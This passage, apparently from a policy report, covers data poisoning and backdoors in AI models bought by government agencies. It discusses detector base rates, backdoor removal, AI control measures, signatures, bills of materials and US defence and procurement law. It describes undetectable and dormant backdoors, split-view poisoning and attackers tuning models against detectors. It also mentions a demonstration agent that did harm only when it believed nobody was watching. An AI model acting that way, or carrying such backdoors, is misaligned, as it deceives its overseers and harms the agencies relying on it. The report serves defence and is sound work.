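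In both constructions the attacker trains the model, so the proof doesn't show that an outsider could plant an undetectable backdoor by poisoning data. Nobody has extended the stronger version to a modern language model trained in the usual way. Backdoors planted through data may well leave traces, as many in TrojAI did. The result matters most to an agency that rents a hosted model from a company it doesn't trust, because no number of queries can rule out a backdoor.

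### What an alarm is worth

Even a good detector gives misleading results if bad models are rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of bad models and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. An agency runs it on a repository of a million models, of which 1 in 10,000 is bad. (This last rate is invented, since nobody knows the real one.) The detector would flag 95 of the 100 bad models, along with 49,995 of the 999,900 good ones.

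| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad models | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Good models | 49,995 | 949,905 | 999,900 |
| Total | 50,090 | 949,910 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 50,090 alarms are right, or about 0.2%. The general formula, for a share p of bad models, a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f, is

share of alarms that are right = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

In TrojAI's test sets, where about half the models were poisoned, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. A detector that performs very well in a competition can therefore be nearly useless for scanning a repository.

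An alarm from the detector is more likely to be correct when the agency already has grounds for suspicion. If investigators think there is a 10% chance that a supplier's model is poisoned, an alarm raises that to about 68%. False alarms may also be manageable for a small agency. If it tests 20 models, it can expect only one false alarm, which a specialist can investigate.

Running a different detector on the flagged models also helps. If the detectors' mistakes were unrelated, about 3.5% of the models flagged by both would be poisoned, and a third detector would raise that to about 41%. In practice the mistakes would overlap, because a natural trojan that fools one detector is likely to fool others. Even so, TrojAI's testers found that combining detectors from different groups usually worked better than the best single detector.

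A pass is also some evidence that a model is clean. In the example, it lowers the chance that the model is bad from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 190,000. But this assumes that the detector catches 95% of the backdoors that attackers actually use. If a competent attacker has already tested the model against the same detector, a pass is very weak evidence.

### Cleaning a model without finding the backdoor

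An agency that can't tell whether a model has a backdoor could still try to remove one. TrojAI began working on removal in its last years. One method, selective amnesia, trains the model on clean data with random labels until it loses both its original task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the task with a small set of correct examples. Other methods delete parts of the network that the backdoor seems to use, or correct the model's internal activity while it runs.

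The programme scored these methods by how much of the backdoor they removed and how much of the model's ability they kept:

fidelity = (A₀ − A₁)/A₀ × C₁/C₀,

where A is the backdoor's success rate and C the model's accuracy on normal inputs, before (0) and after (1) treatment. A method that cut a backdoor's success from 100% to 10% and accuracy from 90% to 81% would score 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

On image classifiers, deleting weights scored 0.52 and reduced the accuracy of models that never had a backdoor to about 51%. A method that corrected the model's internal activity scored 0.97 and did almost no damage, but it was trained on 288 similar classifiers, half with known backdoors. An agency would rarely have such a collection.

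Goldwasser's proof doesn't rule out removing a backdoor that no one can detect. Reese and colleagues credit other work by Goldwasser and colleagues with showing that removal could be practical without perfect detection, but they also call complete removal an unsolved problem. A tester who can't find a backdoor before trying to remove it also can't confirm afterwards that it is gone.

### Working with a model that nobody can clear

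Banerjee and Aarne recommend AI control, which assumes that a model may be compromised and limits the harm it could do. They compare it to "zero trust" in network security, where even logged-in users must prove that they are allowed to take each action. They also call it the least developed of the defences they discuss. Most of the measures an agency could take now are more conventional, as in the case of the export-control office.

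#### Limits on what the system decides

Suppose the office's assistant marks 1,600 of the day's 2,000 documents "routine". Officers could read a random 5% of those, or 80 documents, on the same day. If ten of the 1,600 belong to a smuggler's shipment, officers have a 40% chance of reading at least one of them that day. With thirty, the chance is 79%. Random checks work against any kind of poison, including kinds nobody has thought of, because the attacker can't influence which documents the office draws.

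The office could also let the assistant move documents up the queue but not down. Any document that meets a simple written rule, such as one covering new companies that export controlled items, would go to an officer however the assistant ranked it. The assistant would save less time, but a backdoor could no longer delay the most sensitive cases.

An AI agent that can send messages or change files needs tighter limits. Banerjee and Aarne suggest narrow tasks, an isolated environment and logs that people review. Constant, visible supervision would also stop the demonstration agent that did harm only when it concluded that nobody was watching, though such an agent might be wrong about whether it is being watched.

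#### A second model

Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy models from several developers and have staff check the models' answers against each other. If the office ran a second assistant and the two disagreed on 5% of documents, officers would have to read 100 disputed documents a day.

This helps only if the same poison hasn't reached both models. Developers train on much of the same web text, so a poisoned Wikipedia snapshot could affect several companies' models. Fine-tuning data can also create this problem. Phantom Transfer found that the same dataset shifted the preferences of models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Alibaba. If the office fine-tuned both assistants on the 20,000 documents that its contractor had labelled, they might give the same wrong answer. The office would do better not to fine-tune the second model, or to train it on labels from other people, even if that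 made it less accurate.

#### Clean copies

The office should keep dated copies of its data, its labels and every version of its model, stored where accounts used for daily work can't change them. A copy is useful only if it predates the poisoning, and a backdoor may lie dormant for a year, so last week's copy isn't enough. Signatures and provenance records can show that a stored file hasn't changed since someone saved it, but not that it was clean at the time.

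Old copies also make detection easier. An agency that fine-tunes a model has the versions from before and after, whereas TrojAI's detectors did not have both. It can run the two versions on the same documents and see where their answers differ. Draganov and colleagues suggest comparing the versions' internal activity as well. Neither comparison would reveal a fault already in the base model.

Filters need checking too. Banerjee and Aarne recommend planting known malicious samples in a dataset to see whether the filter removes them. If the filter stops removing them, somebody may have tampered with it.

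#### Exercises for staff

These measures depend on people continuing to check the assistant's work after it has been right nearly every time for months. Airports face a similar problem with baggage screeners, so they project images of fake weapons onto the X-ray screens. The office could put old smuggling cases into the queue, have the assistant mark them "routine", and see whether officers object. It should run the exercise without warning and remove the test cases before anyone acts on them.

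The case of the Chinese ship suggests that intelligence analysts need a different exercise. A trainer could circulate a report with one invented claim and time how long analysts take to trace it to a source. Switching the assistant off for a day every few months would also be worthwhile, because an office that can no longer handle 2,000 documents without it will be under great pressure to keep using it even after beginning to suspect the model.

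#### The cost of starting again

How much work recovery takes depends on where the poison entered. If it was on a web page that the assistant looked up, staff can block the page in minutes. If it was in the labels, the office has to relabel the documents and fine-tune the model again. At two minutes per document, relabeling 20,000 documents takes about 670 hours, or roughly four months of one person's work. The fine-tuning probably costs less than the relabeling.

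If the poison is in the base model, the office can't retrain that model itself. It has to either wait for the maker to retrain it or switch to another model, and then repeat its fine-tuning and tests. To train a clean replacement, the maker would first have to find the poisoned text, which may be very hard if the only clue is that the model sometimes gives a wrong answer.

Rechecking a poisoned model's past decisions could take more work than replacing the model. In Banerjee and Aarne's fictional story about a poisoned coding assistant, developers discover the backdoor after nine months, and companies have to rewrite everything the assistant produced because they can't tell good code from bad. In the same period, the export-control office's assistant would have marked some 304,000 of about 380,000 documents "routine". Rereading those at two minutes each would take one person more than five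 years. If investigators had found the trigger, say a company's name, the office could reread only the documents that contained it.

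## What can hashes, signatures and bills of materials prove?

An agency that can't tell whether a model is poisoned can still find out where it came from and whether anyone has changed it since, usually with hashes, digital signatures and bills of materials. These tools work well against an intruder who swaps or alters a file, but they can't show that the version originally recorded was clean.

### Hashes

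A hash is a number that a program computes from the contents of a file. SHA-256, a common method, gives a number of 256 binary digits whatever the size of the file. Anyone who runs it on an identical file gets the same number, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody has found two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the export-control office hashes its 20,000 labelled documents today and gets the same number next year, it can be sure that the documents and labels haven't changed.

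The office has to keep the hash somewhere an intruder can't reach. A hash shown on a repository's download page gives little protection, because anyone who can replace the file could probably replace the hash too.

### A dataset made of web addresses

An image dataset published as a list of web addresses has no single file of pictures to hash. The maintainers can visit each address while compiling the list, compute the hash h of the picture there, and publish it beside the address. Anyone who later downloads the dataset computes the hash h′ of each downloaded picture and keeps the picture only if h′ = h. The table shows what happens to pictures that are still online.

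| What happened to the picture | Does the hash match? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | The downloader rightly keeps it |
| A stranger bought the domain after the listing and put up a different picture | No | The downloader rightly discards it |
| The website's owner shrank it so that the page would load faster | No | The downloader discards a harmless picture |
| Somebody poisoned it before the maintainers listed it | Yes | The downloader keeps a poisoned picture |

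The check therefore stops split-view poisoning, in which an attacker changes pictures after they are listed, but it also discards much of the data. Carlini and colleagues had the original pictures from a 2018 download of Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3.3 million captioned images, and fetched the same addresses again in 2023. Of the pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the original hash. Requiring a match would have discarded 1.8 million pictures, or 62% of those still available.

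Nearly all of those changes were presumably innocent, since the researchers knew of no real attack of this kind. A downloader worried mainly about expired domains could drop only the pictures whose domains had changed owners since the listing. That would keep most of the data, because few pictures are on such domains, but it would miss a picture that an intruder had replaced on a website whose owner had not changed.

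A perceptual hash barely changes when someone crops or resizes a picture, but Carlini and colleagues advise against using one because an attacker can design a poisoned picture to have the same perceptual hash as the original. Distributing the pictures themselves would avoid the loss, but size and copyright usually rule that out.

If maintainers add hashes to an old list by downloading the pictures again, anything an attacker swapped in the meantime becomes the official version. Hashes are also useless if nobody checks them. Two old collections of celebrity faces, PubFig and FaceScrub, came with hashes, but Carlini and colleagues found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them.

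Hashes are even less useful for text from the open web. They can show that two developers have the same copy of Common Crawl, the large web archive, but there is no trusted original to compare its pages with.

### Signatures

A digital signature ties a hash to a person or organisation. The signer keeps a private key secret and makes a matching public key available to anyone. To sign a model, its maker computes the hash, combines it with the private key to produce a signature, and publishes the signature with the model. A user recomputes the hash and uses the public key to check that the signature matches it. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this file. That person may still have been careless or dishonest, or may have stolen the key.

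The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, now has a common standard for signing models, called OpenSSF Model Signing. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues presented it on behalf of Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (2025). A single signature covers a list of hashes, one for each of the model's files. If the maker includes the chat template (the script that formats users' messages), changing it invalidates the signature, just as changing the weights would.

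Keeping a private key safe for years is difficult. Sigstore, a free signing service, instead issues a short-lived certificate linked to the signer's online account and records each signature in a public log. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment with this method on Kaggle, Google's platform for sharing models and datasets. Users uploaded models as usual, and Kaggle automatically signed each one in the uploader's name.

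Users can spot an impostor from a signature only if they check the signer's name. OpenSSF claims that users would no longer have to guess whether a model came from Meta or an impostor, but whoever published the fake Privacy Filter on Hugging Face could have validly signed it as "Open-OSS". Only users who knew that the real one came from OpenAI would have noticed anything wrong.

Automatic signing is also only as secure as the account. If an intruder uploaded an altered model with a stolen password, Kaggle's method would presumably sign it in the owner's name, although the owner could find the unexpected signature in the public log. A break-in at the platform would be worse. Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* that when a registry signs for its users, downloaders can't detect a change made inside the registry. This is a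 practical concern, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 got administrator-level access to some of its machines. Makers who sign on their own computers, with a key that the platform never has access to, avoid both problems but have more work to do.

#### Modified and hosted models

A signature no longer applies once anyone modifies the model. Users often quantise a model, which means rounding its weights so that it runs on cheaper machines. The quantised model has a different hash, so somebody has to hash and sign it again. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that the largest models exceed a terabyte, and argues that current methods are too slow to repeat this at every stage. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model may behave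 well at full precision and differently after quantisation, so the maker's signature on the original gives limited assurance about the quantised version.

An office that rents a hosted model has no file to check, and the provider can change the model without notice. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) cites a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. The paper adds that users could not return to an earlier version and had no public list of changes.

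#### How many models have signatures?

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Hugging Face matters much more because anyone can publish there, but its signing figures are old and very low. Schorlemmer and colleagues compared it with three registries of ordinary software in 2023.

| Registry | Policy on signing | Share signed in 2023 | Share of signatures that were valid |
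|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java packages) | Compulsory | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub (packaged applications) | Optional, with a dedicated tool | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI (Python packages) | Discouraged, then abolished in May 2023 | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face (models) | None | 0.1% | 23.9% |

On Hugging Face, the researchers found valid signatures on 296 of 2.02 million individual changes to models, or about one in 6,800. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) counted repositories instead and found signed changes in 132 of 63,182. A valid signature of this kind covers only one change, and the next change to the same model may be unsigned. Hugging Face also did not share its users' public keys, so outsiders had to rely on the platform to tell them which signatures were valid.

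These counts predate OpenSSF's standard, so the share of signed models may be higher now, though it is unlikely to be high. Batzolis and colleagues still blame a lack of widely adopted standards for the many models that have no integrity check.

A platform that wants usable signatures on most of its models will probably need to require them and provide a tool that rejects faulty ones. Maven Central required signatures and got them, though more than a quarter were faulty. Docker Hub's tool rejected faulty signatures, but few people used it. Publicity about attacks such as SolarWinds had no measurable effect on signing on either platform. This comparison does not settle whether governments should make signing mandatory.

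### Content credentials

Content credentials are signed records of the history of a single picture, video or recording. They follow a standard from an industry coalition called C2PA. A camera that supports the standard records the device and the time, adds the picture's hash and signs the result. If someone later crops the picture in an editing program that also supports it, the program adds a signed entry that describes the edit and links to the earlier record.

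Valid credentials establish that particular devices and programs attached this history to this exact file, but not that the picture shows what it seems to show. If an army disguises its tanks to mislead the other side's software, a camera that hasn't been tampered with will sign an accurate record of the disguise.

Missing credentials prove nothing, because most cameras don't create them and many websites remove them from uploaded pictures. An agency that trained only on pictures with credentials would have few to use. Credentials are more useful for checking the few pictures that matter individually, such as the photograph behind an intelligence report.

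### Safer file formats

Some older model files use a Python format called pickle, which can contain code that the computer runs when it opens the file. Cesarano and Monperrus recall that in February 2024 researchers found about a hundred models on Hugging Face that ran malicious code on any machine that loaded them. Safetensors, a newer format, holds only numbers and a description of how to arrange them, so opening the file can't run an attacker's code.

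Converting a model from pickle to safetensors stops the weights file from running code when it is loaded. It doesn't cover scripts that come with the model, such as the program that the fake Privacy Filter told users to run. Nor does it change what the model has learned, so a backdoor survives the conversion.

### Build records

A build record describes how a file was made. Under SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), the best-known scheme for software, the service that turns source code into a finished program records which version of the code it used, which steps it followed and the hash of the result, then signs the record. At SLSA's higher levels, the service must be isolated from the developers so that they can't forge the record. In the SolarWinds operation, intruders inserted their code while the company was building its product. A build record is meant to expose this kind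 of difference between the source code and the program that customers receive.

For a model, the equivalent record would list the hashes of the training data, the training code, the settings and the finished weights. This record is hard to check because repeating the training on the same data gives slightly different weights. A sceptic can often rebuild an ordinary program from the same code and compare the two results bit by bit, but this doesn't work for a trained model. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that a matching hash doesn't show whether the maker followed the recorded procedure. They also find that SLSA can't properly represent a model with several parents from different organisations. Such models are common because developers merge and adapt each other's work.

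Researchers are trying to get around this by recording the training as it happens. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) lists several such projects, including Atlas, which relies on protected areas of a computer's processor and a public log. If these projects work, a government could stop relying solely on the maker's word about which files went into a model. The record would still have to cover the random numbers used in training, because Goldwasser and her colleagues showed that someone can hide a backdoor in them.

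### Bills of materials

AI bills of materials are the machine-readable lists that officials asked for in 2025. Developers mostly write them in SPDX, a format from the Linux Foundation, or CycloneDX, from the security non-profit OWASP. Both formats were originally for ordinary software and now have fields for models and datasets.

Governments broadly agree on what the list should contain. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said in 2023 that software bills of materials should cover AI models and their data, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published detailed minimum contents under seven headings: the document itself, the system, its models, its datasets, its infrastructure, its security and its performance. For each dataset, the developer should give a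 hash and explain where the data came from, how it was collected and processed, and how people labelled it.

CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) came out two months later. Agencies from more than a dozen countries wrote it together. It applies to all software, including AI, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials*.

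The G7 document is voluntary and allows gaps. Someone who writes a bill of materials without access to the model file may enter "unknown" for its hash, as the export-control office would have to do for a hosted model. The working group also warns that a bill of materials is not enough by itself and must feed into tools that track known flaws.

#### What public models would put on the list

Erfan and colleagues tested whether Hugging Face holds enough information to fill in a bill of materials. From about 2.9 million models, they took the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads and ran a free OWASP program that collects whatever a model's page contains and writes it up in CycloneDX format. Because the researchers generated these bills themselves, the results show what model makers disclose, not how many publish their own bills.

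The average score for completeness was 54 out of 100, and all scores fell between 46 and 69. The average overstates how complete the records are, because every model received all 20 points for required fields, including items the program can supply by itself, such as the document's own serial number. In the part that covers training data, limitations and safety, the average was under 20%. About 73% of the models had a licence on record, but only 38,542 (39%) named any training dataset, and only 211 had what the researchers counted as a meaningful description. Models with fewer downloads are probably documented less well.

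Naming a dataset also doesn't identify exactly which data a developer used. Two developers who both truthfully list LAION-400M may have trained on different pictures because they downloaded it in different years. Only hashes of the data each one used would reveal the difference.

The contents of a bill of materials may also be false. Batzolis and colleagues note that one can be forged, and that a very detailed one may help an attacker. The export-control office's, for example, would disclose that the office trains on its own archive, which a patient smuggler would want to know. In a draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, Sharif complains that SPDX and CycloneDX record a model's ancestry without any cryptographic way to verify it. The G7 list does include the author's signature, but that would establish only who made the claim.

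Even with ordinary software, different tools still produced different bills of materials for the same program, according to officials at the July 2025 meeting that Hamer and colleagues summarised.

### A valid signature on poisoned data

Suppose the office's contractor signs all 20,000 labels, including the 90 that one employee falsified. The hash matches, the signature is valid and the bill of materials names the right dataset, but the office's model still learns from the false labels. These checks would also miss a poisoned web page that a crawler collected before anyone hashed it, or a backdoor that a model's maker planted deliberately. One official at the 2025 meeting made a similar point about certifying how companies develop software, comparing it to a clean kitchen that can still produce dangerous food.

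This objection is correct about detection, and a "signed" label could do harm if staff took it to mean "safe". OpenSSF's account of the Kaggle experiment opens with the question of how platforms can ensure that models are "authentic and safe", but a signature can show only that they are authentic. The objection applies only to poison that was present before somebody vouched for the data, however. It doesn't apply to an intruder who uses a stolen password to replace the office's weights, provided the office signs them with a key the intruder doesn't have. Impersonation and stolen passwords are also better documented than poisoned training data.

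Defenders of these tools reply that accountability and fast recall are worth having even when the signed data is bad. Accountability works well when the signers are identified and under contract. If each of the contractor's ten labellers signs their own 2,000 labels, the office can trace a false label to the account that produced it. It can then recheck that person's work first, which takes a tenth of the time needed to recheck the whole set. The contractor can't later claim that the office altered the file. Accountability fails if labellers share a login or a thief signs in someone else's name.

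Signatures work badly when the signer is a stranger. The user behind the malware that JFrog found on Hugging Face came back under a new name within hours, and a signature would have identified only an account that the user was willing to lose. A foreign intelligence service would hardly mind if a signature were traced to its front company, as long as it could not be traced any further.

Recall is the stronger part of the reply, and one case has already needed it. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B. This raised the same practical problem as an attack on AI systems, although it wasn't one. Cesarano and Monperrus write that nobody could list all the image generators that developers had built from the dataset. With complete bills of materials, each owner could have searched for the dataset's name or hash and known the same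 day whether a system was affected. Hamer and colleagues quote an official who already uses bills of materials for ordinary software to find only the components that need to change, and who called this "a big help".

The records would have to be far more complete than they are. Suppose a model descends from a second model, which descends from a third, and each has a 39% chance of having its training data listed. If those chances were independent, the data would be listed for all three models in about 6% of cases (0.39³). A recall also can't begin until somebody finds the poison and publishes the discovery in a form that other agencies can search for. Even complete records won't reveal a backdoor that nobody has noticed. The search identifies models that trained on the bad data but can't show whether the data changed them, so the owners would still have to test or replace them.

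Recalling poisoned data nonetheless saves the most time when detection is weakest, because one investigator's discovery can then protect every agency that used the same dataset. The office can start without its suppliers' help by hashing the documents, having the labellers sign their batches and recording which data went into each version of its model. It would probably have to list the base model's training data as "unknown".

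## What do United States law and guidance already require?

The export-control office can hash its own files, but it can get records from a supplier only if the supplier agrees or a law or contract requires it. United States law so far requires suppliers to do little about poisoned data. Congress has told the Pentagon to write security rules that cover data poisoning for its AI contractors, but it set no deadline. Most other measures are advisory, though some narrower rules already apply, including a ban on the Chinese company DeepSeek's models in defence work and a new contract clause for certain purchases of language models.

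### The defence act of December 2025

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year to set policy for the armed forces. Kraus (2026) writes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has taken place in these acts. The act for fiscal year 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. Its four sections most relevant to data poisoning all impose duties on the Secretary of Defense.

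| Section | What the Secretary must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1512 | Adopt a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity | 16 June 2026 |
| 1512 | Report to Congress on the department's current practices | 31 August 2026 |
| 1513 | Develop a security framework and write it into contracts | None |
| 1513 | Update Congress on progress | 16 June 2026 |
| 1532 | Remove AI made by DeepSeek or its backer, High Flyer | 17 January 2026 |
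| 1533 | Set up a team to assess AI models | 1 June 2026 |
| 1533 | Finish a standard method of assessment | 1 June 2027 |
| 1533 | Assess all major AI systems | 1 January 2028 |

#### The policy and the framework

The policy under Section 1512 must address a list of threats, which AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces in full in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). The list includes "model serialization attacks" (the malicious model files described earlier), model tampering, prompt injection and supply chain attacks, but not data poisoning. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) summarises the section as if data poisoning were on the list, but the phrase comes from Section 1513. The policy must also set standards for protecting systems "against corruption and unauthorized manipulation",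 which officials could easily read as covering poisoning. They could also write a policy that concentrates on scanning files and blocking prompt injection and includes little on training data.

AGORA's text of *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) calls for a framework of security practices that covers supply-chain risks, "including counterfeit parts or data poisoning risks". The Secretary of Defense must then change the department's procurement rules, or take similar action, to make contractors follow the framework. This duty will apply to anyone who develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI under an agreement with the department. The technology they must protect includes model weights and "data used in the development of such system".

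As written, that definition is broad enough to cover web text used in pre-training. But the framework places duties only on the company with the contract. If a model maker trained on LAION's pictures and sold the model to the Pentagon, the framework might require the maker to check each picture against a hash. LAION's maintainers, who have no contract, would not have to publish any hashes.

Congress wanted the strictest requirements for the systems that most interest attackers, and it told the Secretary to give priority to the most capable ones. That priority makes sense for theft, because the weights of an advanced model are worth stealing, but it suits poisoning less well, because a narrow system trained on a small dataset can be more exposed. The framework must also match security to the damage that tampering could do, so the department could still give such a system high priority.

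The Secretary must "weigh the costs of slowing the development and deployment" of AI against the security benefits of any new requirement. A contractor who objects that recording the source of every document in a training set would take too long can therefore cite the statute. Congress did not specify how much weight to give delay, so that will depend on who is Secretary.

The framework must build on the department's existing schemes as far as possible, particularly the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks whether contractors protect non-public government information, such as technical drawings. CMMC is an awkward basis for rules about poisoning. Controls on who can log in would help against an intruder who replaces a file, but text scraped from the web is already public. The department would need new requirements to establish where that text came from and whether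 anyone altered it.

On 13 July 2026 the department suspended the next stage of CMMC's rollout, so for now new contracts can require only CMMC self-assessments, according to National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2*. In October a task force outlined further changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The AI framework would therefore extend a scheme whose future is uncertain.

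#### Did the Pentagon meet the June deadlines?

It is unclear whether the department finished the Section 1512 policy and the Section 1513 update on time. It does not seem to have publicly announced either one. That is weak evidence of delay, because Congress did not require the department to publish them, and the update, like the August report, goes only to congressional committees. Neither section sets a penalty for being late.

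Contractors would have no new duty under Section 1513 even if the department had met both deadlines. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that the section sets no deadline for the framework or the contract requirements. It adds that CMMC began with the act for fiscal year 2020 and was not final until autumn 2025.

#### The ban on DeepSeek

Section 1532 is the firmest of the four. It gave the department 30 days to remove AI developed by DeepSeek or High Flyer from its systems and devices, according to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1532*. The ban also covers companies in which High Flyer owns at least 20%. Contractors may not use this AI to perform a defence contract, though they may still use it for other customers.

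The Secretary is required only to "consider issuing" guidance against AI from other companies that are based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or under those countries' influence. The Congressional Research Service describes the section as a general ban on systems from those countries, which goes further than the text. Alibaba's Qwen models and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used to investigate the July break-in, are not banned unless the Secretary issues that guidance. If he does, it will also bind contractors.

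A ban based on a model's maker is practical because officials can enforce it without being able to detect a backdoor. But it does nothing about an American model that someone else has poisoned. It is also unclear whether the ban covers a model that an American company built by modifying DeepSeek's weights. Developers often adapt each other's models, but the definition doesn't mention this case. The law firm Freshfields warns that contractors need to look into where an AI system came from and who owns its maker. Public models often have poor records of both.

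The Secretary can waive the ban for research, testing, counterterrorism and "mission critical functions", among other purposes. The exception for "mission critical functions" could allow many uses. The exception for testing is more obviously needed, because nobody can look for backdoors in DeepSeek's models without running them.

#### Assessing the department's own models

The team under Section 1533 must produce a standard way of assessing AI models that includes testing procedures, security requirements and documentation of how developers built each model (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533*, 2025). The department could use the documentation requirement to demand AI bills of materials, although the section doesn't mention them.

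The department must then assess every "major" AI system. A major system has at least 500 users in the department each year, affects an information system whose compromise would do serious harm, and supports military operations or the department's other work. The general chatbots on GenAI.mil are likely to qualify. A target-recognition model with 200 users would not, even if a wrong answer could do great damage, but the team's guidelines for evaluating future models might still apply to it.

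Kraus doubts that the assessments will be as cautious as the text suggests. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and it sets up a "Barrier Removal Board" to deal with whatever slows AI down. Kraus thinks Congress and the Pentagon agree more closely on cybersecurity. How the department treats poisoning may therefore depend on which office takes charge of it. Poisoning may get serious attention if the department regards it as a security threat, but testing for it could look like a barrier if it is just one more item on a list of model tests.

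#### Intelligence agencies

Four more sections of the act apply to intelligence work. The National Security Agency (NSA) must write guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states, and the Director of National Intelligence must have DeepSeek removed from intelligence systems.

Section 6603 comes closest to a rule for models downloaded from a public repository. It extends the intelligence agencies' AI policies to publicly available models hosted in classified environments, and AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603* notes that it applies only to those agencies. The Congressional Research Service reports that the policies must include standards for testing common uses of AI. Such tests would probably miss a backdoor, but the agencies will at least have to test the public models they host.

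Section 6602 may instead increase exposure to poisoned models. It requires intelligence officials to identify AI systems that other agencies in the intelligence community could reuse, and to adopt policies that support reuse. Reuse saves money and avoids repeated vetting, but if a reused system contains a poisoned model, more agencies will be running it.

### Rules for civilian purchases

The four Pentagon sections don't apply to civilian agencies. If the export-control office belonged to a civilian department, its protection would come mainly from procurement rules.

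#### The GSA clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for much of the federal government. On 28 September 2026 it issued a contract clause on language models, which took effect on 19 October. A March draft was titled "Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems". According to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026), the June version had a narrower title about safeguarding data within language models, and the final clause kept that focus.

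Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains that the clause applies when GSA buys a system in which a language model is an important feature, and government data will go into the model or come out of it. Several of its requirements would help against poisoning:

- The supplier must give 30 days' notice before a material change, such as replacing the model.
- It must report an incident affecting government data in the model within 72 hours of discovering it, send daily updates and preserve the evidence for 90 days.
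- It must pass certain requirements on to subcontractors that handle government data, and check that they can meet them.
- It must make certain disclosures, including about modifications for foreign governments.

The notice of changes may be the most useful, because the office would have a month to run the old and new models on the same documents, if the supplier gave it access to both.

Legal 500 mentions no promise that the base model's training data was clean. If a model's maker finds poisoned web text in its training data, that may not count as an incident affecting government data, so the office might never be told.

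Whether the requirements cover data labelling also depends on how an agency divides its purchases. If the company that sells the assistant hires the people who label the 20,000 documents, the requirements should extend to them. In the example, the office hired the labelling contractor itself. The clause might not apply to that contract, which is for labels rather than a language model.

At the end of a contract, the supplier must delete government data and any fine-tuned weights, including backups. This protects secrets, but it could hinder an investigation if someone discovers a dormant backdoor a year later, because investigators would want those weights. The contracting officer can order an exception in writing, and an agency concerned about poisoning should ask for one before the contract ends.

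#### "Unbiased AI" terms

In December 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget told agencies to require "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" from the language models they buy. The Pentagon is also covered and issued its own contract language in October 2026. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that contractors have 15 business days to respond to a written notice about a suspect output. For riskier uses, officials may also ask how the vendor trained and evaluated the model.

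The policy targets political slant that a company builds into its own product. But an official who suspected that an outsider had planted a falsehood in a model could use the same procedure to demand an explanation. The procedure would work only for faults that users notice.

#### Cloud authorisation

Federal agencies generally use cloud services that have passed a security review under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). The review covers how a provider runs its service, such as who can log in and how quickly it fixes known flaws. These controls make it harder for an intruder to swap a model's weights, but the review doesn't establish how another company trained a model in the provider's catalogue.

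Suppliers under the GSA clause can use FedRAMP materials as evidence that a subcontractor is fit to handle government data. That is reasonable, but an official who sees "FedRAMP authorised" beside a model's name may assume someone has examined the model.

#### Excluding suppliers

The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 lets the Secretaries of Homeland Security and Defense and the Director of National Intelligence order agencies to exclude a risky supplier or remove its products. Congress can also single out companies for exclusion by law. The law firm Freshfields compares the DeepSeek ban with a 2019 provision restricting telecommunications equipment, particularly Huawei's.

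An exclusion order must name a company or product, so it does little to stop someone who uploads models under a new name every few hours. The government can also issue one for reasons unrelated to tampering, as with the order against Anthropic that Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* describes.

### Advice that nobody has to follow

The most detailed official advice on poisoning is *AI Data Security*, which the NSA published on 22 May 2025 with CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* summarises its ten recommendations, which are meant mainly for government agencies and companies that run critical infrastructure.

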